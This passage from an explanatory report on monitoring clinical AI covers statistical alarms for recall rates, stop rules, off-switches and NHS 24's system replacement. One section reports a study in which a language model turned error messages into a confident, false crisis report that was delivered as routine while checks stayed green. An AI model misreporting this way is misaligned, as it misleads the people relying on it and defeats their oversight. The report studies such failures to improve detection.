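highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*).

If half of all harms go unnoticed, 3,000 cases with no reported harm rule out only harm rates above 1 in 500. The share of harms that get noticed may well be low for AI. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy centre, points out that patients and families are often the first to spot harm but usually can't tell that a hospital is using AI. Incident registers, including ECRI's new scheme for AI, depend on the same people noticing.

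Here the sceptics have a very good case. No pilot of ordinary size can establish that an AI component rarely causes serious harm.

### An alarm for the recall rate

Changes in the rate of common events are easier to detect. Suppose a software upgrade raises the share of women a model recalls from 13% to 39%, about what happened in Grampian's worst months. A cumulative-sum alarm keeps a running score to detect the change.

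1. Start the score at zero.
2. Add 1.10 each time the model recalls a woman.
3. Subtract 0.355 each time it doesn't, but never let the score go below zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches 7.

The numbers 1.10 and −0.355 measure how strongly each result supports a recall rate of 39% over the normal 13%. A recall is three times as likely at the higher rate, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. A mammogram that the model clears is less likely at the higher rate (61% rather than 87%), and the natural logarithm of 0.61 ÷ 0.87 is −0.355.

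At the normal rate, the average change per case is

0.13 × 1.10 − 0.87 × 0.355 = −0.17,

so the score keeps falling back towards zero. After the upgrade it is

0.39 × 1.10 − 0.61 × 0.355 = +0.21,

and the score climbs to 7 in about 33 cases. A busy unit would get the alarm on the day of the upgrade.

False alarms will still happen because recalls sometimes cluster by chance. With a limit of 7, false alarms come at least about 1,100 cases apart on average (e⁷, by a standard result for this kind of alarm). Raising the limit to 9 would put them at least 8,100 cases apart on average and delay a true alarm by only nine or ten cases, which is probably worthwhile for a department that has to investigate every alarm.

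This alarm is designed to detect a large jump. If the rate rose gradually to 20%, the score would still tend to fall, and the alarm might not sound for a very long time. A service would need another alarm with smaller steps to detect gradual changes, and one for falls in the recall rate, since a model that has started to miss cancers may flag fewer women. The London services' weekly swings would also cause more false alarms than the calculation allows for, because it treats every woman as a random draw from the same population.

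The same method is slow to detect rare harm. In the earlier surgical example, an AI doubles the rate of injury from 1 in 5,000 operations to 1 in 2,500. With the limit at 7, the alarm would take about 90,000 operations to sound. A lower limit would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms, and no setting would bring the wait close to 33.

### Fast signals and slow ones

A hospital can learn of a version change before it takes effect. Alert and recall rates, disagreements between readers, queue lengths and unopened cases can reveal a fault within hours or days. Overrides take a little longer to reveal one, since staff need time to form habits. Biopsy results arrive within weeks. Cancers between screenings take up to three years to appear, and rare injuries or a gradual loss of skill may take longer.

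Staged introduction therefore works well against faults that change the amount or flow of work, such as the fraud desk's backlog and many other failures in hybrid pipelines, but poorly against faults that don't. For example, if a model misses one extra cancer in every 5,000 mammograms, no queue gets longer and the people reading the mammograms are unlikely to notice.

A normal reading on a fast signal is therefore weak evidence of safety. It means one group of faults is probably absent, but the hospital still has to collect the slow outcomes to learn about the others.

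### An owner and a stop rule for each handoff

Sebin and Karaman Sebin turn this kind of monitoring into a plan. They trace harm along a pathway with five stages:

- a weakness in the data, the target or the software
- the AI's behaviour
- the way staff handle the output
- the effect on treatment and services
- harm to patients.

For each stage, the paper lists what to measure, who is responsible for it, when to review it, what should trigger action and what that action should be. It leaves the numbers to each hospital, because an acceptable delay or error rate depends on staffing and on what the alternative is.

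The table applies their pathway to a screening service where AI has replaced the second reader. The limits on recalls and arbitrations come from the London study, and the other stop rules are illustrations.

| Handoff | What to watch | Owner | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography machine to AI | Version changes, images the AI can't read | Data manager and clinical lead | After any upgrade, go back to two human readers until someone has checked the threshold |
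| AI to arbitration | Recall rate, disagreement with the first reader | The hospital's model owner, with the developer | Suspend the AI if it recalls over two points more than the first reader |
| AI's output to the arbiter | Overrides, unreviewed outputs, time per case | Head of the reading team | Send no new cases through the AI while any flagged case is over two days old |
| Arbiter to assessment clinic | Queue length, waiting times | Clinic manager | Raise the threshold or roll back if arbitrations reach 2.5 times the usual number |
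| Clinic to safety team | Harm and near misses per 1,000 women | Safety officer | Suspend the AI after one serious event that it may have contributed to |

Overrides are the hardest of these to interpret. They may rise because the AI has got worse or because staff have lost faith in it, and may fall because the AI has improved or because staff have stopped checking. The hospital can tell these explanations apart by adding a few unannounced old cases where it knows the AI was wrong and counting how many the arbiters catch.

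Stop rules also have drawbacks. Two human readers may not be free on the afternoon of an upgrade, and people running a service that suspends its AI after every doubtful event will soon be tempted to relax the rule. It's better to debate how strict the rule should be before launch, when nobody is defending a decision already made.

### Failures that leave every check green

Automatic checks can fail without anyone noticing. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies an AI assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. Language models write its messages, while conventional scripts and schedulers run about 40 regular jobs. The system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks.

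Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 failures that reached live use while the automatic indicators stayed green. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in a file, choosing a name that belonged to a control file. Any text in that file switched the assistant into a mode where it sent only a brief acknowledgement, and another component removed such acknowledgements before delivery. The owner therefore got no replies, although every part was working as designed.

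The 60-day failure involved backups to an external drive. The operating system had denied the backup job access, and it also blocked the tools used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which looked the same as finding nothing wrong.

A language model can also disguise an error. A job once failed because of a badly encoded character, and its error messages ended up where its findings should have been. A language model turned these messages into a confident report of a crisis at Hugging Face, an AI company, and the assistant delivered it as a routine digest. Conventional software would probably have sent gibberish or nothing, either of which would have been easier to notice.

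About 70% of the failures came to light because a person read the output and thought it looked odd. Wu also reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have stopped them. Those checks would not have fully prevented any of the incidents, though they would have given partial warning of two. The checks added afterwards would prevent 13 of them from recurring.

The zero is weaker evidence against the tests than it seems, because the collection excludes any failure the tests caught. The failures all come from one system, whose unusually attentive owner classified them together with an AI model. The collection also omits failures that nobody has found yet, some of which may have lasted longer than 60 days.

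A hospital could easily adopt two of Wu's habits. Wu sets aside half an hour a week to read what the system sends people. Wu also tests each alarm by causing the fault it is meant to detect, and this revealed 67 checks that had been running no code for months and therefore always passed. A screening service could test its recall alarm by feeding it a day of invented results at 39% and seeing whether anyone's phone rings.

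### Switching off and going back

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that hospital technology leaders now design an AI tool's off-switch before they launch the tool. UCHealth has an off-switch and full logs for its AI agents, and gives the agents no access to ordering.

How much an off-switch helps depends on everything that happens before someone uses it:

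cases affected = cases per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to switch).

Suppose a service reads 100 mammograms a day, a committee takes two days to decide whether to go back to the old system, and switching back takes one more. With a monthly report, staff would notice a jump in recalls after about ten working days on average, and about 1,300 cases would pass through the faulty arrangement. The cumulative-sum alarm would cut this to about 330. About 300 of those would come from the three days of deciding and switching back, so a faster alarm would achieve little more. A stop rule that lets the person on duty act at once would remove the committee's two days and reduce the total by another 200 cases.

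The service must also have a fallback. If a new version of the model is at fault, returning to the earlier version may be enough, provided it still works. The four American health systems that changed sepsis models had kept the old one running in the background. If the AI itself is the problem, the service needs its former readers, and the switch is of little use once they have left. Staff should also know what happens to cases already in the queue, which may have scores that nobody trusts any more.

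Abandoning an AI tool is easiest before it goes live. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* describes how FMOL Health, a Louisiana hospital group, ended its contract for a billing tool before launch, after installing it proved far more complex than expected.

Developers' updates need a plan as well. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of US radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software updates. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

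This suits recalibration well, since a plan could cover new thresholds for new mammography machines. The London researchers want regulators to support such plans. But a plan covers only the manufacturer's changes to its device, so it would not have covered the machine upgrade in Grampian.

### NHS 24's switch to a new system

Some organisations can't replace a system slowly. NHS 24 runs Scotland's 111 telephone line, which takes about two million urgent care calls a year. Its contracts for the old infrastructure were ending, according to NHS 24 (2025). It replaced its call-centre software, its caller records and the tool that helps call handlers assess symptoms. "We need to replace everything, together, at the same time," its chief information officer, Ann-Marie Gallacher, recalled in IT Pro's *Upgrading mission-critical services with AI, without causing disruption* (2026).

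IT Pro calls the new assessment tool AI-powered. Its supplier, Elsevier, describes it as a reasoning engine that follows clinically governed pathways, so it may rely more on written rules than on a trained model.

Even this replacement was done in stages. NHS 24's *Executive Report to Board* (2025) dates the national roll-out to 21 October 2025 and labels it phase 2. *How NHS 24 and Elsevier are turning uncertainty into confident, clinically safe*, an article by Malone and Evans published by Elsevier, reports that NHS 24 compared the tool's outputs with clinicians' results on the same pathways before the tool went live. In the same article, Gallacher says the project had "big issues" with going live and connecting its systems, but finished on time and on budget.

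The early figures were available quickly and looked good. NHS 24's *Corporate Performance Report* (2025) records that in September 2025, during phase 1, callers waited four minutes on average and 79% got an answer within the target time, well above the required 50%. These figures would quickly have revealed a failing phone system, but they don't measure whether callers with chest pain got an ambulance.

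The share of calls referred to 999, the emergency number, comes closer to answering that question. It had risen for six months in a row, to 9.1%, before the national roll-out. Anyone comparing the months before and after October would have to allow for that trend, or they might attribute to the new tool a change that was already under way. The announcement of the new system describes benefits to staff and patients but gives no safety results, so NHS 24 is better evidence that a service can keep running through a fast replacement than that its callers stay safe.

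### Whether monitoring reduces harm

Sebin and Karaman Sebin acknowledge that there is little evidence that any of this governance protects patients. They cite a 2026 review of 77 frameworks for managing AI in healthcare organisations, which found that many were of limited use in practice. Their own pathway has not yet been tested in a working hospital.

The gap in evidence that monitoring prevents injuries is partly unavoidable. When an alarm prevents an injury, the record shows only the alarm. Hospitals that monitor carefully probably also have more staff and better equipment, so a simple comparison would make monitoring look more effective than it is. And because serious harm is rare, a trial that counted injuries could record none. By the rule of three, zero injuries among n patients would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true injury rate as high as about 3/n.

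A trial could instead measure how quickly hospitals detect faults in the AI. Researchers could introduce alarms and stop rules at a dozen sites in random order, plant harmless faults in silently running copies of the AI, and time how long each site took to find them. This would show whether the alarms work as designed on a ward, and it would take months rather than years, but it would not prove that patients fared better.
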